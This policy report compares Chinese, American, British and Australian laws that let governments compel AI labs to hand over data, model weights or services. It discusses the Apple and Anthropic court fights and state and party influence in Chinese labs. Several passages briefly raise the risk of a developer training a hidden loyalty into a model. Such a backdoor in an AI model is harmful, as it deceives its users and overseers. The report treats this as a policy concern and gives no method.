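China's Data Security Law of 2021 gives officials a more direct way to obtain user data. It defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise, which is broad enough to include model weights. Police and state security officers may collect data to protect national security or investigate crimes after a "strict" approval procedure, which officials run themselves, and whoever holds the data must cooperate. A company that refuses faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, roughly $7,000 to $70,000, and its managers face smaller fines. Companies also need official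 approval before they give data stored in China to foreign courts or police. A Chinese lab that kept its American users' conversations in China therefore could not lawfully hand them over under an American warrant without Beijing's approval.

China's Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, a term that covers nearly any company with an online service, to give the police and state security organs technical support and assistance. This could go well beyond handing over files and include, for example, building a tool that searches every user's conversations for signs of dissent. Amendments in force since January 2026 kept this duty. They also wrote the Communist Party's leadership into the law, raised some fines and added an article on AI that provides for research support and closer monitoring of risks.

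Under separate Chinese rules in force since September 2021, makers of software and network equipment must report security flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning about them. The rules also forbid people to share unpublished flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. An AI lab would have to report flaws in its own products, but the deadline doesn't cover flaws that its models find in other companies' software. An intelligence agency could ask for those under the National Intelligence Law.

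### American laws

The All Writs Act of 1789 lets federal courts issue the orders they need to carry out their other powers. Prosecutors have used it to seek a company's help with a search warrant, such as unlocking a phone. Judges consider how closely the company is connected to the case, whether the government needs its help and how heavy the burden would be. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) says the All Writs Act fills procedural gaps and gives the government no independent power to compel production, which made courts sceptical when the FBI wanted Apple to write new software. Prosecutors can use an ordinary warrant to get a suspect's conversations from an AI lab, so they would mainly need the Act if they wanted the lab to do extra technical work, and it would be a poor tool for obtaining model weights.

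Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each target. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote the procedures, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviewed them every year. The two officials could then send directives to communications companies. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that the section lapsed on 12 June 2026 but that directives already in force continue until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that this allows collection until 17 March 2027. Members of Congress were still arguing about renewal in late November.

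A company that runs a chatbot probably counts as a communications provider under Section 702, because it stores its users' messages. In FISC (2023), a heavily redacted opinion, the court considered one company's argument that the definition of a provider didn't cover it. Congress widened the definition in 2024. A Section 702 directive could reach a foreigner's conversations with a chatbot, but is unlikely to reach the model's weights, because they aren't communications.

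Once the old directives expire, the government will generally need a court order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. In June two Republican senators, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged the administration to draft an executive order, "if necessary", to fill the gap. A company that received a demand under such an order would have to decide whether the demand was binding, and might lack the protection from customers' lawsuits that Section 702 provided.

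The Defense Production Act of 1950 could let the government demand more from a lab than any other law. Rozenshtein distinguishes several powers within it. The government may put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders, which agencies do regularly, and may force a company to accept a contract. It may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions the president considers necessary for national defence, though officials have barely used this power since the Korean War. Finally, it may demand information, a power President Biden used to make AI developers report on their training, safety tests and model weights, under an order that has since been rescinded.

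In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its model, Claude, on the Pentagon's terms. If the Pentagon wanted only to remove the contract's limits on use, Rozenshtein explains, it could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. Anthropic could reply that it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government. An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would be harder to defend, because a retrained model looks like a new product and the Act doesn't clearly let the government demand one. Such an order might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

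An order to surrender the weights would face another obstacle. The original Act let the government requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. A lab could argue that the government may now compel it to sell a service but not to hand over the weights.

Under eCFR's *§ 333.64 Violations, penalties, and remedies*, wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison or both, and the government may also ask a court for an injunction. Rozenshtein expects that an objecting company would comply under protest and immediately ask a judge to suspend the order, which can take only days.

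The Act is temporary. *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026) moved its expiry from 30 September to 11 December 2026, and the president signed the stopgap law on 2 September (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). Unless Congress extends the Act again, most of these powers will lapse, as they did for some weeks in late 2025. President Trump says existing laws are enough to control AI, but experts cited in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) warn that nobody has tested such tools against frontier models.

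### Britain and Australia

Under Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister can send a telecommunications or internet company a technical capability notice. The company must maintain the ability to carry out surveillance warrants, which may mean removing encryption that it applied itself. A judicial commissioner, who is a current or former senior judge, must approve the notice first. The company can ask for a review or complain to a special tribunal, but it must not reveal the notice without the minister's permission. Amendments passed in 2024 also bar the company from making changes that would reduce the access it can give while a review is under way.

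A chatbot with British users probably falls under this law. A notice could stop its maker from encrypting conversations in a way that even the maker couldn't read. The law seems to give the government no way to take the model's weights for its own use, because the law's purpose is to ensure that companies can comply with warrants.

Australia's Assistance and Access Act of 2018 covers almost any company that provides an online service or software to people in Australia. The heads of police and intelligence agencies can order a company to give help it is already able to give. The Attorney-General can order it to build a new capability if the communications minister agrees. Neither kind of order needs a judge's approval, but agencies still need a warrant for anything that required one before the Act. A company ordered to build a capability can demand that a technical expert and a retired judge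 assess the order.

The Australian law also forbids notices that would make a company build or leave unrepaired a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A secret loyalty to the government in a model that everyone uses would presumably count, but a weakness aimed at one suspect's account would not. Agencies may also ask for technical information, and a court might have to decide whether that includes model weights.

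### The laws compared

| Law | Who issues the order | Judge approves first | Company can appeal | Company may speak | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Law (China) | State security, police or military intelligence | No | Only a complaint to the authorities | No | Up to 15 days' detention for obstruction, or prosecution |
| Counter-Espionage Law (China) | State security | No | Against penalties, not the request itself | No | Data-law fine; up to 10 days' detention for obstruction |
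| Data Security Law (China) | Police or state security | No | Against a fine, under general law | Secrecy laws apply | 50,000–500,000 yuan |
| Cybersecurity Law (China) | Police or state security | No | Against a fine, under general law | Secrecy laws apply | Fines on company and managers |
| All Writs Act (US) | Federal court, at the government's request | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless sealed | Contempt of court |
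| Section 702 (US, lapsed; old directives run on) | Attorney General and intelligence director | Yearly procedures, not each directive | Yes, in a special court | Only rough totals | Contempt of court |
| Defense Production Act (US) | President or an agency acting for him | No | Yes, by suing | Yes, unless classified | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| Technical capability notice (UK) | Minister | Yes | Review, then tribunal | Not without permission | Court injunction |
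| Assistance and Access Act (Australia) | Agency head or Attorney-General | No | Limited court review | Only statistics | About A$10 million at 2018 rates |

China, like other countries, compels companies to help the state and to keep that help secret. A frontier lab could easily afford the maximum fine under China's Data Security Law or the US Defense Production Act, so detention, prison and the loss of licences or contracts are the more serious threats in both countries.

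The countries differ most clearly in whether anyone outside the government can cancel an order. American, British and Australian companies can take at least some of their objections to judges whom the government can't easily dismiss. Chinese companies can complain, and can sue over some penalties, but the courts and the security agencies both answer to the Communist Party. Of the laws in the table, Australia's looks most like China's, because it doesn't require a judge's advance approval and it broadly bans disclosure, but an Australian court can find that an agency exceeded its powers.

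AGI could also remove one of companies' usual defences in democracies, that a demand would take too much work. American judges weigh the burden on the company, and the British and Australian laws require officials to consider whether a demand is proportionate and technically feasible. Apple could object to the work of writing new software to unlock a phone. If an AGI could write the same software in an hour, a company would have to rely on other objections, such as the danger to its customers or the lack of a law authorising the demand.

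### How to read the National Intelligence Law

Many foreign critics read Article 7 as an unlimited duty to obey. A few weeks after the law passed, Tanner's *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law* (2017) called its obligations "ill-defined and open-ended". *How China's Intelligence Law Backfired* (2024), an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, goes further, arguing that the party announced it would compel its citizens and companies to steal secrets from the rest of the world. A Canadian member of parliament similarly describes the law as compelling all Chinese nationals, at home and abroad, to work with state agents on request (transcript on openparliament.ca).

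The law's wording requires companies to assist intelligence officers, but it does not require them to go out and steal. Article 14 covers only necessary help, and Article 7 applies only in accordance with the law. Article 28 punishes people who obstruct the agencies, but it leaves unclear whether simply declining to help counts as obstruction. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, relied on a narrow reading in 2018, when it gave American regulators an opinion from Chinese lawyers that the government could not order it to plant backdoors in its equipment.

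The drafting history is ambiguous. CCAS's *China-National Intelligence Law*, from an Indian research centre, compares the final text with a draft of May 2017 and concludes that the drafters had to soften some requirements and be less explicit about whom they apply to. The softer requirements favour the narrow reading, but the vagueness gives officials more room to decide who must help.

On balance, the narrow reading fits the law's wording better, but it gives a Chinese company little protection. Jerome Cohen, an American scholar of Chinese law, warns in *New Regulations on Discipline from CCP's Central Commission for Discipline Inspection*, while discussing amendments to the Counter-Espionage Law, that the secret police are free to ignore any Chinese law when they think it desirable. *China's new intelligence law codifies espionage* (2017) describes the National Intelligence Law as partly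 a catch-up measure that consolidates existing practices. If the agencies already obtained help without the law, its limits are unlikely to restrain them now. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* adds that the law gives the agencies the very broad purpose of supporting party rule.

On either reading of Article 7, a foreign customer should assume that the party can get a Chinese lab's weights and any data that the lab's staff in China can reach. If an intelligence officer asks for the weights, the broad reading obliges the lab to hand them over. On the narrow reading, the lab's lawyers could argue that the request was unnecessary, but they would have to persuade officials who answer to the same party as the officer. Other officials could meanwhile retaliate against the lab without mentioning intelligence work.

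The readings still differ on what would change this. If the party's power came from Article 7, repealing the article would free Chinese companies, and a convincing legal opinion could reassure their customers. If it comes from the party's control of courts, regulators and police, neither would help much. Keeping data and weights abroad might help more, provided nobody in China could reach them. That condition matters because, NCSC warns, the security laws may compel Chinese employees of American companies to assist with intelligence.

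Compliance is also less automatic than the unlimited-duty reading implies. A lab with rare skills may be able to delay or bargain, especially when officials disagree about what they want from it. How far it can do so depends on its relationship with its rulers, which can't be determined from Article 7.

### What the texts leave out

Figures on how often officials use these powers are incomplete. Australia publishes yearly counts of its notices, and American companies may publish rough totals of the national-security orders they receive. British companies can't reveal individual notices without permission, and Chinese intelligence agencies release no comparable figures. Even good statistics may not settle debates over these powers. Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024, but CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit — and can't explain* (2026) reports that supporters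 and critics couldn't agree on what the numbers showed.

The texts also can't show whether officials respect the legal limits. PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §1881a*, a copy of Section 702 from before it lapsed, provides for compliance reports to the court and Congress every six months and reviews by inspectors general. This gave people outside the agencies a regular chance to find violations, although much of what they found stayed secret. In spring 2026 the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee asked the administration to release the court's latest order within 15 days, but by late June it had apparently not done so. China's law commits the authorities to investigating abuses, but no independent body checks whether they do, so the lack of published violations there is no evidence that the agencies stay within Article 8.

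Counts of formal orders would also miss cases where a threat was enough. A power that officials never formally use may be useless, or it may be so intimidating that companies comply without an order. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, as saying that officials can sometimes get what they want simply because a power might be available. Hegseth didn't have to win in court if the threat alone changed Anthropic's behaviour. Other leading AI companies had reportedly already agreed to the Pentagon's terms.

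Some of what outsiders know about secret orders comes from employees. Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed much of the government's surveillance under Section 702. AGI would make the bans on disclosure in these laws much easier to enforce, because carrying out an order would take fewer employees.

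## Court fights between governments and companies in democracies

Companies rarely fight a government order in public. Apple has done so twice, over encrypted data, and Anthropic once, over military use of its AI. These disputes test whether a company in a democracy can refuse a government and survive.

### Apple and the FBI

In December 2015 a married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone but not its passcode, and the phone might erase its data after ten wrong guesses. On 16 February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple under the All Writs Act to write software that would remove this protection, so the FBI could try every passcode by computer.

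Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, published a letter opposing the order, and the company asked the judge to withdraw it. Apple argued that the Act didn't authorize the order, that Congress had chosen not to require such help, and that forcing it to write code violated its freedom of speech. It estimated that the job would take up to ten employees as long as four weeks. It was more worried that police everywhere would then ask for the same tool.

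A magistrate judge in Brooklyn refused the government a similar order in a drug case, but his decision didn't bind the judge in California. On 21 March, the day before the California hearing, the government asked for a delay. A week later it announced that it had opened the phone with outside help, and it dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on the question.

Apple was not penalized and kept its customers, but the FBI still got into the phone. If a government had its own AGI that could find a way into any phone, it might not need to ask Apple for help, and Apple would have no request to refuse.

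### Apple and the British order

Early in 2025 the British government gave Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain its ability to carry out surveillance warrants. The notice targeted Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the encryption keys for a user's iCloud data on the user's own devices, so Apple can't read that data even when it receives a warrant.

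Apple stopped offering the feature in Britain that February. Martin (2026) reports in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that this appears to have been enough to comply there. Apple also challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the only British court that can hear certain national-security cases.

The US government then took Apple's side. President Trump compared the British demand to what one hears about China, and his director of national intelligence ordered a legal review. Britain later narrowed the demand to users in the UK, and Apple went back to the tribunal to fight the narrower version (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). Apple therefore owed part of its success to a government more powerful than the one it was resisting. Few companies could count on such help, and an American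 AI lab in a dispute with Washington could not.

For almost two years British ministers would neither confirm nor deny that the notice existed. Apple told the tribunal that this prevented meaningful public discussion (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Challenges UK Secrecy Over iCloud Encryption Order*). On 19 November 2026 three judges agreed that the government hadn't shown that confirming the notice would harm national security, and they confirmed its existence themselves.

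The judges have not yet considered whether the UK's technical capability notice to Apple is lawful, and its contents remain secret. They are likely to hear that question in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that users outside Britain could still turn the feature on as of 21 November. British users will have gone without it for about two years before Apple can argue in court that the notice is unlawful. If AI progress is fast, the ruling may not matter to a government that has had its way for two years while the case was pending.

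### The two uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts of the Anthropic case in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The company received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

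In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which covered lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for such warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

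Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or spy on military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because using the Act would treat Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation would treat it as a danger.

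Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help with the changeover. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, who called Anthropic a hostile party. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

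### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two different laws, which courts review in different ways, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on defence procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Emergency request | Granted, 26 March | Refused, 8 April |
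| Main ruling | Designation unlawful, 27 August | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September |

In the California case, Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a protected subject, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for that response. The government could still win by proving that it would have responded the same way without that speech. The government argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without comment.

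Lin didn't believe this. The limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and the Pentagon did so only after the dispute reached the press. Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Lin ruled that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also thought Section 3252 didn't apply, because it concerns covert sabotage and Anthropic had disagreed openly over a contract.

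The government abandoned much of its position during the case. It conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the government's lawyers said contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the Pentagon. They also stopped arguing that Anthropic might switch Claude off during a battle, since the company can't reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

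The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the other law. Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. They considered it Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of a new technology, according to the summary of the opinion in Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, they had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were enough to indicate a potential risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

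Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing, she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach", and Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box".

Rao's worry is reasonable, because a developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model and the Pentagon's tests might miss it. But any lab could do this, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic stood out because it had refused a demand and criticised the government in public. If officials can exclude a developer because its model is unpredictable and they don't trust the company, they can exclude any developer they choose.

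*D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (CCIA, 2026) raises a similar concern. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) adds that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

The rulings concern different laws, so neither cancels the other. Contractors may deal with Anthropic, but the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably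 agree to a rehearing. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings for the executive, but that is a short record to predict from.

### The price of refusing

Before Lin suspended the measures, more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they had doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its Pentagon-related revenue, and several billion dollars in 2026. Lin suspended the measures within four weeks of Hegseth's announcement, so nobody knows whether the estimate was right.

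The D.C. Circuit was less concerned about the harm when it refused in April to suspend the other designation. It described the harm as a "relatively contained risk" to one private company, compared with judges managing military suppliers during a war. Anthropic remains one of the leading AI developers, but a smaller lab that depended on government contracts might have gone bankrupt before a judge heard its case.

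Anthropic also had a model the government wanted. In April, weeks after the designation, the company announced Mythos, which it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

So the government's need for the technology, as well as the courts, gave Anthropic some protection. An AGI that no rival could match might give its maker even more bargaining power. But it would also give the government a stronger reason to take control instead of bargaining, as Hegseth had already threatened to do.

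### The case for the Pentagon

Thompson's point that nobody elected Amodei is strongest for military decisions, because Congress controls the military's budget and can restrict what it does. If each supplier could add its own rules, officers would have to plan operations around several companies' policies, which might change during a war. Michael told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander could not reasonably depend on getting an exception that way.

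Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, puts the point more moderately than Hegseth did. He argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that the Pentagon can't rely on an essential supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. The Pentagon says it has no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, according to a Fox News report that WFMD reposted. The British government argues similarly that elected governments and independent judges, not company boardrooms, should decide questions of public safety.

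These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but much weaker reasons for telling thousands of contractors to cut off a company even for work unrelated to the military. Amodei had accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The argument from democracy also depends on Congress having decided what is lawful. If surveillance law predates AI, as Amodei argued, "all lawful uses" leaves the defense secretary to make many decisions that no legislature has considered.

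### When a competitor accepts

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards that OpenAI and the Pentagon said they had agreed on as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge because OpenAI is a competitor. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in their personal capacities.

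A lab's refusal can prevent a use of AI only if nobody else will supply it. Suppose five labs could do the work, and each has an 80% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the government finds a willing supplier about two times out of three. If punishing one lab lowers the other four's chance of refusing to 60% each, the chance that all five refuse falls to about 10%.

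Anthropic's refusal was still useful as a warning. The public and Congress learned what the Pentagon was asking for, and outsiders can read the resulting court records. But refusal would matter most if the lab refusing were far ahead of the others. When several labs have similar systems, a law that binds all of them would restrain the government far more than one company's contract.

### Orders that never reach the public

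Court records overrepresent companies with the money and confidence to fight, and they miss disputes that stay secret. Yahoo fought an American surveillance order in a secret court in 2007 and 2008, under threat of a $250,000-a-day fine, and lost. The government didn't release most of the documents until 2014. The British notice to Apple became public because *The Washington Post* reported it. Even the tribunal's ruling on secrecy may not make other cases public, because, as the tribunal noted, the government can settle or withdraw a case to avoid confirming a notice.

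Cases in which companies quietly comply are even harder to count, because a contract doesn't show whether a lab agreed with "all lawful uses" or feared being punished as Anthropic was. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, which suggests that some companies will keep their objections to themselves.

Governments can also retaliate quietly. Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic by not giving new contracts to companies that ignored it. Those companies would have no order to challenge, and might never learn why they didn't get the contracts.

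## Ownership, party and military-contract records of Chinese AI companies

No leading Chinese AI company has challenged its government in open court as Anthropic did, so no ruling shows how far one could refuse. Researchers instead rely on party rules, company registers, stock-exchange filings and army contract notices. These records show who has a role inside a company, who owns part of it and who buys from it, but they are weaker evidence of who would decide how the company used an AGI.

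### Party committees

A party committee is a Communist Party organisation inside a company, made up of employees and managers who belong to the party. China's Company Law provides for party organisations in companies and requires each company to provide the "necessary conditions" for their work, such as rooms and time. The party's constitution requires a party organisation wherever three or more full members work, so even a small AI startup may need one.

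In a state-owned company, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, the party constitution gives the committee vaguer tasks: carrying out party policy, seeing that the company obeys the law, leading the trade union and promoting the company's healthy development. The committee has no automatic seat on the board and no veto over products, so its influence depends heavily on who runs the committee. At ByteDance, which owns TikTok and trains some of China's best-known AI models, a vice-president has served as party secretary and so answered to both the chief executive and the party.

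The party reported that about 1.88 million companies outside the state sector, or 73%, had party organisations at the end of 2017. That percentage implies a total of only 2.6 million companies, but China had some 27 million registered private companies at the time, so the party must have left most small firms out of its count. The share of all private companies with a party organisation is closer to 7%. Large companies are much more likely to have one, and the big technology companies all do.

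The measured effects of party ties concern money and labour more than control. In a 2008 study of private firms, Hongbin Li and colleagues found that owners who belonged to the party got bank loans more easily and ran more profitable companies. Zhiqiang Dong and colleagues found in 2016 that private firms with party organisations were more likely to pay into social insurance for their workers. Lauren Yu-Hsin Lin and Curtis Milhaupt examined the charters of listed companies from 2015 to 2018, when the party was pressing state-owned companies to write its role into theirs. Only about 6% of private companies wrote the party into their charters, mostly in symbolic language.

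None of these studies can fully separate cause from selection, because a company that wants loans or official goodwill has a reason to welcome the party in. They also average over thousands of ordinary firms, and the party presumably watches a frontier AI lab more closely than most of them.

ByteDance's history suggests that regulators' power to close a company's products matters more than the party committee inside it. ByteDance already had a party committee in April 2018, but the committee had not prevented the offence that led regulators to shut down the company's popular joke-sharing app that month. The next day, ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, published an apology in which he promised to strengthen party work in the company and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

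A committee would probably be most useful to the party as a source of information. Some of its members may work on training runs or security, and they could report a founder who was building hidden loyalties into a model. But if AGI replaced most of a lab's employees, the party would lose most of its informants there, which would give it a reason to want more direct control before then.

### Golden shares

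China's government also takes golden shares, which are small holdings with special rights, like the U.S. government's golden share in U.S. Steel. Chinese officials call them "special management shares" and have used them mainly in companies that publish news and video.

In April 2021 a company owned by three state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, which holds licences for its domestic apps. One of the three was a fund set up by China's internet regulator. The stake gave the company the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, an official with a background in internet regulation. According to press reports, he votes on business strategy, investment plans and senior appointments. In January 2023 a company under the same fund bought 1% of Guangzhou Lujiao, a media subsidiary of Alibaba, and an official from the regulator's side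 also joined its board.

The state's director holds one of three board seats, so the other two directors can outvote them. The stake matters only if the company's articles give the state's director a veto, or if the others are afraid to outvote someone sent by their regulator. Weibo, a social media company in which the same fund holds a similar 1%, has told American investors that the state's director can veto certain decisions on content and future financing. Weibo had to disclose this because its shares trade in New York. ByteDance is privately held, so it doesn't have to disclose whether its state director has a veto.

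ByteDance has said that its Chinese subsidiary needed the shareholding to obtain news licences and that the shareholding has no effect on business outside China. The licensing explanation is plausible, but the claim about foreign business is harder to judge because a company's foreign and domestic businesses share owners, managers and engineers. Still, both stakes are in subsidiaries rather than parent companies, and neither was designed to control AI.

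The state could also take a golden share in a frontier lab, with a veto over model releases or over who gets access. It doesn't need a golden share to control what chatbots tell the Chinese public, because since August 2023 providers of public chatbots have had to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. But a golden share would give the state a representative who learns of decisions before they take effect, and with AGI that advance notice could matter more than the vote.

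### State money in private companies

The state's ordinary investments are far larger than its golden shares. Chen (2026), in *How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips*, reports that state-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that a data company tracked in China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. Lazarus (2026), in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, reports that government-linked investors took part in fewer than 10 AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025.

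These figures do not show that the state owns 90% of China's AI startups. The first figure covers money promised to investment funds in all industries, and the rise since 2021 is partly due to foreign and private investors pulling back. A deal also counts as government-linked even if the state puts in very little of the money.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded the Hangzhou lab through his hedge fund and refused outside money for years. In spring 2026 he sought outside investment to pay for computing power, after raising his combined direct and indirect ownership to about 84%, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. In May, journalists expected the Big Fund, the state's main semiconductor fund, to lead the investment.

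DeepSeek's founder, Liang, was the largest investor in the company's funding round that closed in June, with about 20 billion of roughly 50 billion yuan, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026). The other investors, led by the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL, had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time at a $50 billion valuation* adds that they got no voting rights and can't sell for five years. The one exception was the state's AI investment fund, which bought its shares directly and kept its vote.

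DeepSeek never announced the funding round and has no routine duty to disclose its finances. Outsiders learned the price partly from a stock-exchange filing by Anhui Korrun, a listed luggage maker that had put money into a fund that bought a stake. The fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, which implied a value of 350.88 billion yuan for the whole lab, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026). The company register showed that the state AI fund held about 0.28% and the outside investors' partnership about 8.52%, as reported in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026).

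These figures are consistent. At that valuation, 0.28% is worth about 980 million yuan, close to the 1 billion that the state fund reportedly paid, and the partnership's 8.52% is worth about 30 billion. With Liang's 20 billion, the total is about 51 billion, which matches the reported size of the round. If the lab had been worth 400 billion, as one of Jiang's sources said, the state fund's 1 billion would have bought only 0.25%.

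A second funding round in October brought in much more state money. Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) repeats details first published by The Information, a technology news site. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports the register entries that followed.

| | First round, June 2026 | Second round, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
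| Money raised | About 50 billion yuan | 105.5 billion yuan |
| State investors' part of it | 2% | 27% |
| State AI fund's payment | 1 billion yuan | 1 billion yuan |
| Main investor partnership's share of DeepSeek | 8.52% | 17.3% |
| Value of DeepSeek afterwards | About 351 billion yuan | About 616 billion yuan |

The state investors in the second round included the telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two large securities firms. Together they paid about 28 billion yuan, which buys 4% to 5% of DeepSeek at the new valuation. All outside investors now hold roughly a quarter of the company. Liang should therefore still have a comfortable majority, even if none of the second-round investors gave up their votes.

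### What a vote of 0.28% is worth

The state fund's vote gives it no formal power to decide anything, because Liang can outvote it on everything. The US government's 9.9% share of Intel is about 35 times as large as the fund's share. This leaves open why the fund would insist on a vote that can't change any result, and why Liang would grant one to the state but refuse one to Tencent, which paid ten times as much.

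The fund may have taken a direct stake partly to get access to information. A direct shareholder in a Chinese limited company can read the minutes of shareholder meetings and the board's resolutions, and can ask to inspect the accounts. Investors in Liang's partnership own a share of the partnership rather than of the company, so they have to rely more on what he tells them. The fund's position may also be a courtesy to the state, or an initial stake that it can enlarge later. The published terms fit all of these explanations.

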